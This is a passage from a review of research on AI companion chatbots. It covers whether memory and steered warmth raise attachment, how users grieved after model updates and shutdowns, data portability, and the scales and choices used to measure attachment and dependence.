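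The trial can't establish that memory improved reliance by making people readier to accept good suggestions without making them careless about bad ones. The two estimates fit that explanation, but the interval for impossible suggestions also includes an increase of half a suggestion. Memory may have made people slightly more willing to accept suggestions of any quality, or the second result may be due to chance.

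The task has other weaknesses. The list of impossible uses for a paperclip included replacing a compass needle, which a magnetized steel paperclip can do, so the study may have counted some people as overreliant when they were right. A task about paperclips is also very different from asking for advice about a marriage, where a chatbot's knowledge of the user might matter more.

The results for disclosure give memory a little more support. A language model split participants' messages into statements and counted those that revealed a feeling, an opinion, a personal experience or a fact about the person. The count rose from day to day in every group, and rose faster with memory. It averaged 3.34 in the memory group and 3.04 in the control group, a difference of about 10% that was not quite significant after correction (*p* = .052). The extra disclosures were mainly opinions and personal experiences.

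But people in the memory group did not rate their conversations as deeper or more intimate, and did not report telling the chatbot more about themselves. The count doesn't show whether they were mistaken, because "my sister is wrong about this" counts the same as a confession. In terms of social penetration theory, memory may have increased how much people disclosed without increasing the depth, and closeness did not increase. The trial therefore offers weak support for the first step of the disclosure argument and none for the second.

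Another result shows that memory was not the only difference between the groups. After the first session, people in both personalized groups were less inclined than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may dislike a model that seems to know them too soon. This can't explain the result in the memory group, because that version had no past conversations to draw on during the first day. The researchers also note that the personalized versions had different instructions from the control, including to match the user's tone. Brandt and Wang found that people preferred a chatbot that did not copy their style.

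Worse instructions probably did not hide a benefit of memory for closeness. On the first day, the memory and control groups differed by only 0.05 points in closeness, which then grew at nearly the same rate in both.

### A month with memory and warmth

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial that varied memory and relationship-seeking behaviour separately. The participants were 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population by age, gender and race. They talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

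The researchers controlled the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a language model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Adding the vector made the model express emotions, claim experiences of its own and signal that it cared about the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers used five settings between these extremes. Steering suits a long trial because users can't easily talk the model out of it, as they often can with a developer's written instructions.

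Half of the participants used a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations, including facts about them, their emotions, the advice it had given and anything it had said about its own identity. The other half used one that started afresh every day. The researchers also randomly assigned people to talk about either their emotional wellbeing or UK policy.

Participants could easily tell whether the chatbot had memory. When asked if it seemed to remember their previous conversations, those whose chatbot had memory gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for those whose chatbot didn't. The table compares the effects of memory with those of warmth, measured as the difference between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding settings.

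| Outcome (0–100) | Effect of warmth | Effect of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 | +2.98 |
| Feeling that AI seems conscious | +11.01 | +4.53 |
| Finding the AI engaging | +7.40 | Not significant |
| Finding the AI likeable | +5.44 | Not significant |

The comparison favours warmth somewhat, because the relationship-avoiding chatbot was colder than a normal one. Even so, memory's effects are small. The interval for its effect on seeing the AI as a friend runs from 0.47 to 5.50 points, and participants on average still considered the AI more a tool than a friend.

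Kirk and colleagues measured attachment by asking participants each week about their sadness that the week's conversations were over, feeling understood, reliance on the AI, and comfort with sharing personal information. Warmth raised all four, by 6.04, 10.34, 2.71 and 2.47 points respectively. The researchers write that memory "improved some markers of relational health but mostly had null effects". Memory also had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health.

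Where this trial found no significant effect of memory, the true effect is unlikely to have been larger than four or five points out of 100, and may have been zero. The comparison between emotional and political topics suggests this limit, because it also split the participants into two equal groups. Its intervals for the attachment questions extended about two points either side of the estimate, and the intervals for memory should be about as wide.

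Memory seems to have influenced what people thought the chatbot was more than how much they liked it. People may associate recalling a past conversation with having a mind. But a person can think a chatbot is like a friend, or that it seems conscious, without wanting to spend time with it.

The importance of warmth fits earlier research. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) describes a month-long study by Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard in which a computer agent's deliberate relationship-building affected how much people liked and trusted it and whether they wanted to continue.

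### Actual and perceived memory

In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) studied what users think a system remembers, as distinct from what it stores. They followed 24 university students through ten daily conversations with InteLLA, a voice agent that looks up fragments of past conversations and opens each new one by referring to the last. After each five-minute session, the students rated it on seven-point scales.

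When a student rated InteLLA's memory one point higher than usual in one session, their comfort with disclosing was on average 0.165 points higher in the next, after adjusting for how comfortable they already were. Sumida and colleagues tested 20 such links between ratings, and this one (*p* = .001) would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests.

Students who were more comfortable disclosing also enjoyed the session more. Through its link to comfort with disclosing, an extra point of perceived memory went with about 0.08 points more enjoyment in the next session. Perceived memory had almost no other link to later enjoyment. This pattern fits social penetration theory, although the effect on enjoyment is small.

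The links in the other direction were stronger. Students rated InteLLA's memory higher after sessions they had enjoyed (0.343 points for each point of enjoyment), and after sessions in which they had felt familiar with it (0.290) or comfortable disclosing (0.268). InteLLA stored more about the students every day, yet their ratings of its memory did not rise over the ten sessions. Their sense of being remembered depended at least partly on how well they were getting on with it.

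The questionnaire helps explain this, because it measured perceived memory with two statements, one about remembering past conversations and the other about understanding the student. A student who has just enjoyed a conversation is likely to agree with the second statement regardless of what the software has stored. The study also had no comparison group using a version of InteLLA without memory, so it can't show what effect memory itself has. A good week at university might make a student rate everything about InteLLA more highly.

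Kirk and colleagues' trial offers firmer evidence that perceived memory can differ from actual memory. People whose chatbot remembered nothing still rated its memory 33 out of 100 on average. Within this group, people with a relationship-seeking chatbot rated it 13.2 points more personalized than people with a relationship-avoiding one did, so warmth alone apparently made some people feel that the chatbot knew them.

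This makes surveys about memory hard to interpret. Suppose users who say "it remembers me" are also the most attached. Memory could have caused the attachment, but warmth could have caused both the attachment and the impression of memory, or attached users could be overrating the AI's memory. If so, switching off memory in a warm companion might reduce attachment less than we would expect from the survey.

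### Why the trials found so little

Kirk and colleagues suggest that warm chatbots may have created an illusion of memory, leaving little for real memory to add. Their figures count against this as the main explanation, because warmth raised the impression of being remembered by about 13 points, while real memory raised it by about 50. Participants could tell that the chatbot remembered them, but most measures of how they felt about it hardly changed.

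In both trials, participants were paid to talk to a chatbot they hadn't chosen or named, at times the researchers set. Their situation was very different from that of someone who opens a companion app at midnight because they have already told it about their divorce. Yet participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial did become more attached to warm chatbots under these conditions. Since the artificial setting didn't prevent attachment from growing, a good explanation has to identify something that would suppress the effect of memory in particular.

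The choice of topics might have limited the effect of memory. Akbulut and colleagues gave people a new subject each day, so they rarely had to repeat themselves even when the chatbot had no memory. In the longer trial, people chose from 25 topics, but half of them discussed government policy, and remembering someone's opinion on a tax isn't the same as knowing them intimately.

An effect limited to emotional conversations could therefore have gone undetected. If memory raised attachment by four points among people who talked about their feelings and not at all among those who talked about policy, the average effect would be two points, about the smallest the trial could reliably detect. The main analysis did not test whether memory mattered more for emotional topics. This seems a serious gap, because we would expect memory to matter most in those conversations.

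The lack of choice could matter for a similar reason, since people may care about a shared past only with a partner they wanted. Neither trial gave memory to a character that the user had written, so they don't show whether memory and persona editing have a stronger effect together than either has alone.

The short time participants spent with the chatbots is another possible explanation. Akbulut and colleagues' participants talked to theirs for less than two hours over five days, and Kirk and colleagues' for roughly two to three and a half hours over a month. By contrast, *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a Reddit user who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year and became strongly attached through continuity and personalization. That user was also isolated and under stress, so memory is not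 the only possible cause.

The five-day trial provides very little evidence about such cases. Its results are compatible with memory adding up to 0.09 points of closeness per session, and at that rate the gap would pass a full point within twelve sessions. The four-week trial makes such rapid growth unlikely, since memory's effects were still mostly undetectable after about 20 sessions. Slower growth remains possible, and if the argument from shared history is right, a month may be too short to detect it.

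Memory could also have a large effect on a few people even if its average effect is small. If it raised closeness by two points for one person in ten and did nothing for the rest, the average would rise by 0.2 points, which is within the interval for Akbulut and colleagues' trial. People's responses to the chatbot did vary. Closeness rose on average, but the estimated variation between people implies that roughly three in ten felt less close as the week went on.

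Other research suggests who might be susceptible. In the four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, people who initially had more trust in the chatbot and more social attraction to it became more dependent, according to Fabes and colleagues. This doesn't show that memory affects such people more, because they may also become dependent on a chatbot without memory. Kirk and colleagues found that warmth made more people want the AI while liking it less, but they did not run the same test for memory.

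The simplest explanation is that memory has little effect on attachment for most people. They may see a chatbot's recall as a useful feature, like a browser that fills in their address. The trials support this explanation for the first month of use, and anyone who thinks memory is a major cause of attachment has to explain why noticing it changed so little. It is still unknown whether memory affects attachment in people who have confided in the same companion for a year.

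Memory may also matter more when it fails. People in the trials' control groups had no reason to expect the chatbot to remember them, so they had nothing to be disappointed about, but InteLLA's users did expect to be remembered. One student told Sumida and colleagues that InteLLA had forgotten the name of their cat and asked the same questions again. After that, the student stopped trying to build a relationship and used the conversations as speaking practice. The teenagers who kept reminding their characters of past events tried to repair the relationship instead. In both cases people cared about being forgotten, even though the trials suggest that being remembered would not have made them much more attached.

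## Loss and switching: what holds users in place

Someone who has talked to the same chatbot every evening for a year may be attached to it. They may also dread setting up a new one, or open the app out of habit. Customization and memory could strengthen all three reasons for staying, and a company's usage records would look much the same in each case.

### Three reasons to stay

Attachment ties a user to one particular partner. A switching cost is the time, data or fit a user would lose by moving to another system. For example, the user may have to spend an evening rewriting a persona, and a new chatbot won't have the personal details they shared with the old one. Habit means doing something because a familiar situation prompts it, such as opening an app on the bus home.

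To tell these apart, researchers could ask users for the smallest payment they would accept to switch permanently to an equally good rival service. They would randomly assign each user one of three offers, each with different terms for leaving. The payments below are invented.

| What the rival offers | What the user still gives up | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| A blank chatbot | Stored information, the character, the routine | $40 |
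| A chatbot with all the useful information but a different character | The character, the routine | $25 |
| A perfect copy of the memory and the persona | The routine, and the original itself | $5 |

In this example, the $15 difference between the first two payments is the cost of rebuilding what the chatbot knew. The next $20 is what this particular character is worth to its users. The last $5 could reflect habit, or a belief that a copy isn't the same partner. If the new app took the old one's place on the home screen, the habit should soon carry over, but someone who saw the copy as an impostor would still refuse to switch.

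A perfect copy would have to remember the same things and behave like the original, so it would probably need the same model. If users asked a high price to give up the character, that wouldn't prove attachment, since people ask more for a mug they have owned for a few minutes than buyers will pay. Researchers would also have to see which chatbot users went to for comfort.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment, but companies have sometimes changed one of these things and left the others mostly alone. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when the companion service SpicyChat lost its place in Apple's App Store and its iPhone app later stopped working. Users could still reach the same characters on the website, but they complained about losing convenient access on their phones. Habit and inconvenience are enough to explain that reaction. A model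 update, by contrast, leaves the app in place and changes how the partner behaves.

### When the partner changes

In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Companions that had flirted with users began replying "let's change the subject". In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with GPT-5, which many users found colder.

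De Freitas and colleagues compared the two events in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the team classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, made in the 30 days before and after each update.

| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
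| Mentions of mental health among posts about losing an attachment | about 20% | about 15% |

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot felt "gone" or had become "someone else". Sadness and anger about a loss also became more common, especially on the Replika forums.

People who post on such forums are often heavy users, and De Freitas told Boles that they may also have fewer friends offline. The update could also have changed who posted. An earlier preprint, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), reports 3,072 posts in the 33 days before the Replika update (about 93 a day) and 9,721 in the 26 days from the update onward (about 374 a day). If unhappy users who normally stay silent started posting, the share of negative posts would rise even if nobody else's mood changed.

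The preprint's counts also imply that the share of negative posts rose from about 25% to 38%, a smaller rise than the published paper reports, so its size seems to depend on the method. But negative posts clearly did increase, and the Replika forums showed no similar rise over the same weeks of 2022 or after another update in June 2023.

It is harder to tell whether users had lost a partner or a product they liked. In the preprint, 120 Replika users imagined that various things they used had ceased to exist, and rated their reactions from 0 to 100. They expected to be about as disappointed at losing their favourite app as at losing Replika (75 in both cases), but to mourn Replika more than the app or any other technology listed. Mourning ratings averaged 64 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. A switching cost would explain the disappointment but not the extra mourning.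 However, the participants came from Replika's own forum and chat channel, and people often misjudge how they will feel.

De Freitas and colleagues explain the mourning as a response to *identity discontinuity*, the sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. They draw on research in which people relied more on moral character and personality than on memories to judge whether someone was still the same person. Relatives of patients with degenerative brain diseases show a similar pattern. If the same applies to chatbots, a change of manner should matter more than a loss of memories. That would also help explain why memory had so little effect on closeness in the large trials.

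Two controlled experiments in the preprint tested the explanation. One examined whether the option to restore the original companion reduces the sense of loss, as Replika's management had hoped when it gave longstanding users that option in March 2023. The other examined updates that improve the app. The published paper also includes controlled experiments. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) says those experiments and the other studies together show that updates that disrupt an AI's perceived identity cause separation distress rather than just disappointment.

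There is good evidence that some users grieve, but we can't learn much about customization or memory from either update, because both companies changed how the chatbot behaved rather than just removing stored data. A Replika user who had kept every default setting still lost the flirting, and a ChatGPT user with no saved memories still lost the warmth of GPT-4o. To learn whether customization makes the loss worse, researchers would have to compare people who had customized a lot with people who hadn't, ideally after randomly assigning them to those groups. For some users, though, keeping a character's name and backstory was not enough to keep the character.

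An experiment by the companion app Chai comes closer to isolating the effect of stored data. According to Do and colleagues, Chai limited the visible chat history to the last 14 days, and users objected because they returned to older conversations to relive and resume them. So people value the record itself, but complaining about a missing archive is milder than saying a companion has died.

### Thirty disruptions compared

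Do and colleagues collected 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a company changed or ended a companion already in use. In 11 of them, the company removed a service, character or model altogether. For 19 of the cases, they analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after. They compared these with posts in forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider trends.

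Immediately after the changes, users expressed more anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts, and their grief-related language became more emotionally intense. For most outcomes, the immediate response was worse when the company had removed something that supported the relationship, such as romantic conversation or the character itself. This fits attachment better than habit, because blocking a topic doesn't necessarily interrupt a user's daily routine.

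The rise in distress is less surprising given how the researchers chose their cases. They included a change only if users lost the companion completely or there was evidence that users had reacted badly to it, so the study can't show how often updates upset people. Comparing milder with more serious changes is more informative, though 19 cases are few for separating the effects of four risk factors. The software also judged posts by short sequences of words, so it may have misread some exaggeration or roleplay.

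### Companions lost in China

ByteDance's chatbot Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen stopped offering user-created characters on 15 July 2026, as new rules on humanlike AI took effect. The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone* puts Doubao's monthly users at 382 million. Nobody has published a recent count of how many had a companion, but ByteDance said in 2024 that users had built more than 8 million characters.

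Some users grieved before anything had changed. Yan Yongqi, a 19-year-old student, had exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages with her virtual boyfriend. In The Star's *Beijing edict leaves Chinese with virtual lovers heartbroken* (2026), she describes crying at home every day as the shutdown approached. Habit can't explain her distress, because the app still worked. In Fu's *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), Li Linlin, 24, says losing her AI boyfriend was like being "forced to be separated by our parents".

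The shutdown also led many people to try a crude version of the copying test. Jiang (2026) interviewed more than ten users for *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"), and their responses to the idea of a copy differed widely.

A woman whom Jiang calls Yezi had modelled her companion on an ex-boyfriend. She paid to export 35,000 messages, condensed them into a few thousand characters of core memories, and had the companion running on another service within days. The new version had no sense of time, so it couldn't tell her to go to bed. It also no longer seemed to have a life of its own, but she was happy because it was still there.

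Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant, didn't try to move her character. She was among the users who thought a character would not be the same even if all its data and memories moved successfully. At night she read her old conversations until she fell asleep. In the payment experiment, she might refuse even a perfect copy, and a researcher who saw only her refusal could mistake it for habit.

Cheng had bonded with a companion she picked from a list of ready-made characters, much like the Character.AI user who sobbed over a character someone else had created. Another of Jiang's interviewees had spent three full days adjusting a character's voice, down to the tone at the end of particular words, and she missed him badly too.

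Copies often disappointed people. In Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, a postgraduate student says every replacement she configured for her companion fell short. A woman surnamed Chen had modelled a companion on her ex-boyfriend and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. She moved her data to another app and paid for a new version on a third, but the companion never felt the same. Her details are so close to Yezi's that she may be the same woman a few weeks later, in which case Yezi's relief didn't last.

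Tang, who lives in Tianjin, was upset for a different reason. She used Doubao to develop plots with characters she had invented, and gave up on the replacement app because it showed advertisements and the AI kept breaking character. She had lost a good tool, and nothing in her account suggests she thought of it as a partner. Surveys that measure only how upset people are would group her with Li and Yan.

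The public argument made these motives harder to see. According to Jiang, users who campaigned against the shutdown often denied any emotional dependence and said they were defending their digital intellectual property. Some had been treated with contempt when others learned about their companions, so they may have found it easier to claim ownership in public than to admit love. Researchers who count statements such as "it was mine" in protest posts could therefore overestimate the role of psychological ownership.

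Journalists look for people with a story to tell, so these articles are unlikely to include users who switched to another app without much concern. The articles show that some users reacted severely in 2026, but not whether it was one in ten or one in ten thousand.

### Can a stranger take its place?

*How AI Companionship Develops* gives some reason to doubt that a chatbot with no persona is always a poor substitute for a customized partner. Angel Hwang and colleagues followed 110 companion users, who came to see a generic chatbot much as they saw their own. They talked to the generic chatbot only once a week for four weeks, and their ratings of the two began to converge from the third week.

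People needed only about three conversations to see a generic chatbot much as they saw their own companion, and their ratings of the companion strongly predicted their ratings of the generic chatbot. Part of what users see in a companion may come from their own expectations and way of talking, which they bring to the next chatbot, so a year of customization may matter less than they feel it does.

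The researchers gave the generic chatbot the logs of its earlier conversations with each person, so by the third week it had a small shared history to draw on. About a quarter of the people who started the study didn't finish it. If they left because they disliked the chatbot, the convergence looks stronger than it was.

The participants kept their companions throughout the study, so nobody had to choose between the two partners or cope with a loss. Similar ratings therefore don't show that the partners are interchangeable. But the study does weaken the claim that a customized companion is irreplaceable because no other chatbot could come to seem as humanlike or engaging.

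The result is hard to reconcile with the accounts from China, where people found one replacement after another unsatisfactory. Those users may have been disappointed because they were trying to recreate someone. A rebuilt boyfriend who forgets to say goodnight seems like a bad copy, but users have no reason to expect that habit from a new acquaintance. If so, grieving users might do better with a clearly different chatbot than with an imperfect replica. Researchers could test this by randomly offering one or the other to people who have just lost a companion.

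### What users can take with them

Portability is the ability to move one's data from one service to another. In late 2026, users could usually export much more of their data than they could import.

| Service | What users could take out | Where they could put it |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, after its bankruptcy filing in October | An export of their data | No promise that a character could continue elsewhere |
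| Doubao, from July to 15 October | Screenshots or text from a read-only archive | Messages picked by hand could go into a sister app, Maoxiang |
| Qwen, after its shutdown in July | Nothing | No route offered |

Character.AI told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that they could also delete their accounts, and that the platform would close if no suitable buyer came forward. The Next Web says that Doubao users had to build a new character from scratch in Maoxiang, whereas Jiang describes the manual transfer in the table. One of Jiang's interviewees had talked to her character for 673 days but couldn't transfer him because another user had created him.

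General-purpose assistants are easier to leave. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users download their conversations. Custom instructions and saved facts are plain text, so users can copy them into a rival assistant.

None of these exports contains the character itself, which also depends on the model, the memory system and the safety rules. As ifanr's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026) ("When an AI companion company dies") explains, a chat log records what the character said but doesn't determine what it will say next. This is why some people who missed GPT-4o sought the model itself. Fortune (2026) reported in February that they were trying to set up their own versions through the API, which lets outside software use a company's model.

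The usual argument for portability is that it reduces lock-in, where a company keeps customers because leaving is too difficult or expensive. If people can take a character with them, a company that raises prices or makes the character worse will lose users. This benefits attached users as much as people who only want to keep their project notes.

Portability may not weaken attachment, though, and could preserve it, because a bond that would have ended with a shutdown can continue on another server. This is a good outcome for someone who enjoys a companion and otherwise lives well, but a shutdown might have given someone like Chen a chance to stop. She told Sixth Tone that the conversations had become an addiction and made her cling to the past. People may also become more involved with a character once they trust that it will last, although nobody seems to have tested this.

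The evidence on distress slightly favors portability. In 22 of the 30 disruptions, users got no practical help, and Do and colleagues found that immediate reactions to these were worse on several outcomes. But they count refunds, farewell conversations and continued access to an old model as help, along with data export, so the result isn't specific to portability.

An imperfect way of saving a companion may also prolong the distress. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of online companion communities, found that users who believed a change was reversible got stuck in repeated attempts to fix it. Users who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure, but they may already have been less attached or more ready to leave, so deleting a companion won't necessarily bring everyone the same closure.

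### A pull toward AI in general

People can also keep using AI without being tied to any one chatbot. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that emotional use of AI is path-dependent, meaning that earlier choices make some later choices more likely. In their account, someone uses a chatbot for an ordinary task, such as drafting a tense email, and mentions being angry with a colleague. The reply is more comforting than they expected, which changes their opinion of what AI can do. The next time they are upset, they are more likely to go to an AI and less likely to go to a friend.

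Cheng Yu's relationship with an AI began when she asked one how to save her restaurant after a well-known chain opened next door. She then started to talk about how hard the work was, and only later chose a companion.

The main evidence comes from a 28-day experiment in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal, open-ended or non-personal topics. At the start and end, they asked participants whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues.

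| Topic of the conversations | Preference for a human | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Open-ended | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

Because topics were randomly assigned, the difference between the first and last rows is good evidence that personal conversations shifted people's preferences, but weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. People who state a preference on a questionnaire may not act on it by calling a friend less often. A month of daily conversations may also have made AI come to mind more easily when people answered.

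Path dependence differs from habit because it works through beliefs. Someone who habitually opens a chatbot app on the bus may stop when they change jobs and start cycling, but someone who has concluded that AI is good at comforting people will still believe it after their routine changes. Path dependence also differs from attachment because the belief is about AI in general, not one partner. Someone who holds it could lose a chatbot, feel no grief and confide in another the same day. Hwang and colleagues' participants warmed to a generic chatbot in much the same way as to their own, which is what we would expect if path dependence is common.

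Shi and colleagues think that memory and personalization strengthen the pull of confiding in a chatbot by making people more attached. The 28-day experiment didn't test this, and the trials that varied memory found little evidence for it. Shi and colleagues' account doesn't depend on this claim, since a chatbot that forgets everything overnight can still be surprisingly comforting. Portability wouldn't weaken the pull either, because it would make it easier to switch chatbots but not to go back to confiding in people.

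## Measuring attachment and reliance

Usage records don't show why someone keeps coming back to a chatbot. To find out, researchers can question users, offer them choices that require giving something up, or read their conversations. These methods can give different results for the same person, so a finding about "attachment" or "dependence" needs to be read together with the method used to reach it.

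### Questionnaires

Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, interviewed 52 people who had emotional relationships with chatbots, turned their accounts into statements, and tested them on 673 Chinese users. The resulting 20-statement inventory covers the sense that the AI's care is genuine, anxiety about separation, confiding in the AI, and romantic intimacy.

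*Attachment to Artificial Intelligence* (Kasturiratna and Hartanto, 2026) presents a 15-item scale developed in five studies with 1,259 people in Singapore and the US. It includes questions about emotional closeness and about AI replacing other people. Another scale, described by Waseda University, measures anxiety and avoidance, two dimensions taken from research on adult couples. Agreeing that "I often want the AI to express intimacy and commitment to me" counts towards anxiety, and agreeing that "I prefer to keep distance from the AI" counts towards avoidance. This scale measures how a user relates to the AI more than how strong the bond is, so a user with a secure attachment could score low on both dimensions.

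Of the scales Chen and colleagues review, one by Hu and colleagues comes closest to attachment theory, because it covers all four markers of attachment.

Researchers usually check a questionnaire's reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. For *k* statements with an average correlation of *r* between them,

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

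The 20-statement inventory has a high alpha (0.905), but a long questionnaire can reach a high alpha even if its statements are only loosely related. With 20 statements, an alpha of 0.905 requires an average correlation between statements of only about 0.32. Alpha also doesn't show whether the statements measure attachment or something else.

The evidence on that point is mixed. People who called their AI a tool or assistant averaged 2.23 out of 5 on the inventory, compared with 3.59 for those who called it a confidant or emotional outlet and 4.17 for those who called it a friend, partner or family member. However, they described the relationship in the same survey, so the result mainly shows that their answers were consistent. Chen and colleagues also dropped every statement for which agreement would lower the score, because those statements formed a separate factor. Someone who tends to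 agree with survey statements regardless of content will therefore get a high score.

Daily time spent talking to the AI is a poor substitute for asking users about their bond with it. Time correlated with scores on the inventory at 0.27, so it accounted for only about 7% of the variation in scores (0.27² ≈ 0.07).

A high attachment score isn't in itself a sign of harm. Kasturiratna and Hartanto found that higher scores on their scale were associated with loneliness and social anxiety, but also with positive mood and life satisfaction.

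Other questionnaires measure dependence. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) used the first scale in the table below and treated attachment as a separate measure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, developed the second with Chinese college students. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* evaluated the third.

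| Scale | Statements | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Dependency Scale | 11 | Preoccupation, negative consequences, withdrawal |
| Conversational AI Dependence Scale | 20 | Loss of control, withdrawal, using AI to change one's mood, negative effects |
| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | 8 | Excessive trust, compulsive consultation, difficulty functioning without the chatbot |

The third scale has no cut-off for dependence, so it can rank people but can't show how many are dependent. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* likewise warns against treating its own measure as a diagnosis or an estimate of prevalence.

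Many dependence scales also combine items that measure different things. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* found that researchers had adapted some scales from questionnaires about social media, smartphones and fast food. One study's scale included "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". The first item is about losing control and the second is about a bond, but a person could agree with the third just because ChatGPT is convenient.

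A chatbot's memory could raise a user's score on such a scale just by making the chatbot more useful. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* likewise warns that some measures may not distinguish emotional dependence from dependence on a useful tool.

Measuring attachment and reliance separately can change a study's conclusion. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues in which people who used chatbots socially every day became more attached but not more dependent. A single combined score might have hidden this difference.

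### Choices that cost something

People may hide an attachment to a chatbot out of embarrassment or misjudge how much they would miss it. Unpaid use is harder to fake. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to either talk to Replika or play New York Times word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Four weeks after the study ended, they asked whether participants had continued.

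| | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the follow-up | 65 | 65 |
| Continued after the study | 14 (22%) | 40 (62%) |
| Still continuing four weeks later | 6 (9%) | 26 (40%) |

The difference in the second row is 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 25 to 55. This is good evidence that three weeks with a companion app will not hook most people who try it.

Continued use is weaker evidence about attachment. The word games offer a new puzzle every day, which suits a daily habit, so people can keep playing without being attached to the game. Six people still using Replika could include two who had grown deeply attached, and the study wouldn't show it. The participants also hadn't sought a companion, and the researchers had asked them not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which may have kept the conversations shallow. Continued use was self-reported, so people embarrassed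 about talking to a chatbot could have denied it.

To measure overreliance, researchers need advice they know is wrong, so Akbulut and colleagues' paperclip task mixed possible and impossible suggestions. Counting only the bad advice that people accept can be misleading. Suppose memory raises a user's acceptance of good advice from 60% to 80%, and of bad advice from 30% to 50%. She trusts the advice more but is no better at telling good from bad. If 80 of every 100 suggestions are good, she now acts on 16 more good ones and 4 more bad ones. Whether she is worse off depends on how much harm the bad ones do, and a wrong dose of medicine can do far more than a disappointing recipe.

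Researchers can't ethically give people dangerous medical advice to see who follows it, so tests of overreliance tend to use trivial tasks. People may be more careful when more is at stake, or less careful when they are frightened.

A third option is to ask users how much they would have to be paid to let researchers wipe a chatbot's memory but keep its character, or wipe its character but keep its memory. Drawing the price at random, as in the storage-box experiment, would give users a reason to answer honestly, provided the researchers actually deleted what they bought.

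Kirk and colleagues asked a simpler, hypothetical question when calibrating their chatbot: how much would people pay for a month's access, from £0 to £30? This measures how much people want to gain a chatbot, and the mug experiments suggest that they would ask for considerably more to give one up.

The price a user would demand to give up a chatbot's memory is an imperfect measure of attachment. Some users would pay to have a memory deleted because they worry about privacy, so the scale has to allow negative prices. Others would refuse any sum, which makes an average meaningless, so researchers would do better to report the median and the share who refuse. The price also reflects how useful the memory is. A freelancer with no attachment to a chatbot might still want $200 to lose a year of client notes.

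### Saying goodbye

At the end of their trial, Kirk and colleagues measured whether participants would give up time, rather than money, for the AI. They told participants that the servers would shut down and offered a choice between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing the study immediately. Participants earned a fixed wage, so saying goodbye took up their own time. Overall, 44% chose to say goodbye.

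The choice to say goodbye seems to reflect something about the bond. People who said goodbye had rated their sadness at the end of the week's conversations at 65.6 out of 100, compared with 35.9 for those who didn't.

Some people must have said goodbye out of politeness, though. In a parallel study, people had only one conversation with the AI before making the same choice. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month (odds ratio 2.02). If the rate after a month was 44%, the rate after one conversation would have been about 28%, so perhaps well over half of the goodbyes would have happened without a month of contact. The comparison is rough because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies.

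In this test, people said goodbye most often to moderately relationship-seeking chatbots, but they also did so fairly often with the coldest version, and the average difference between warm and cold chatbots was not significant. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Some may have been curious how a cold chatbot would respond, or hoped it would finally be kind, so goodbyes can reflect motives other than attachment.

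### Wanting more and liking less

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep wanting to play long after it stops being fun. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same split in chatbot users.

They measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the AI each day, and wanting by the weekly question about sadness that the conversations were over. For each person, they then estimated whether each measure was rising or falling over the month:

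slope for person *i* = average slope + person *i*'s deviation from it

The signs of the two slopes put everyone into one of four groups.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
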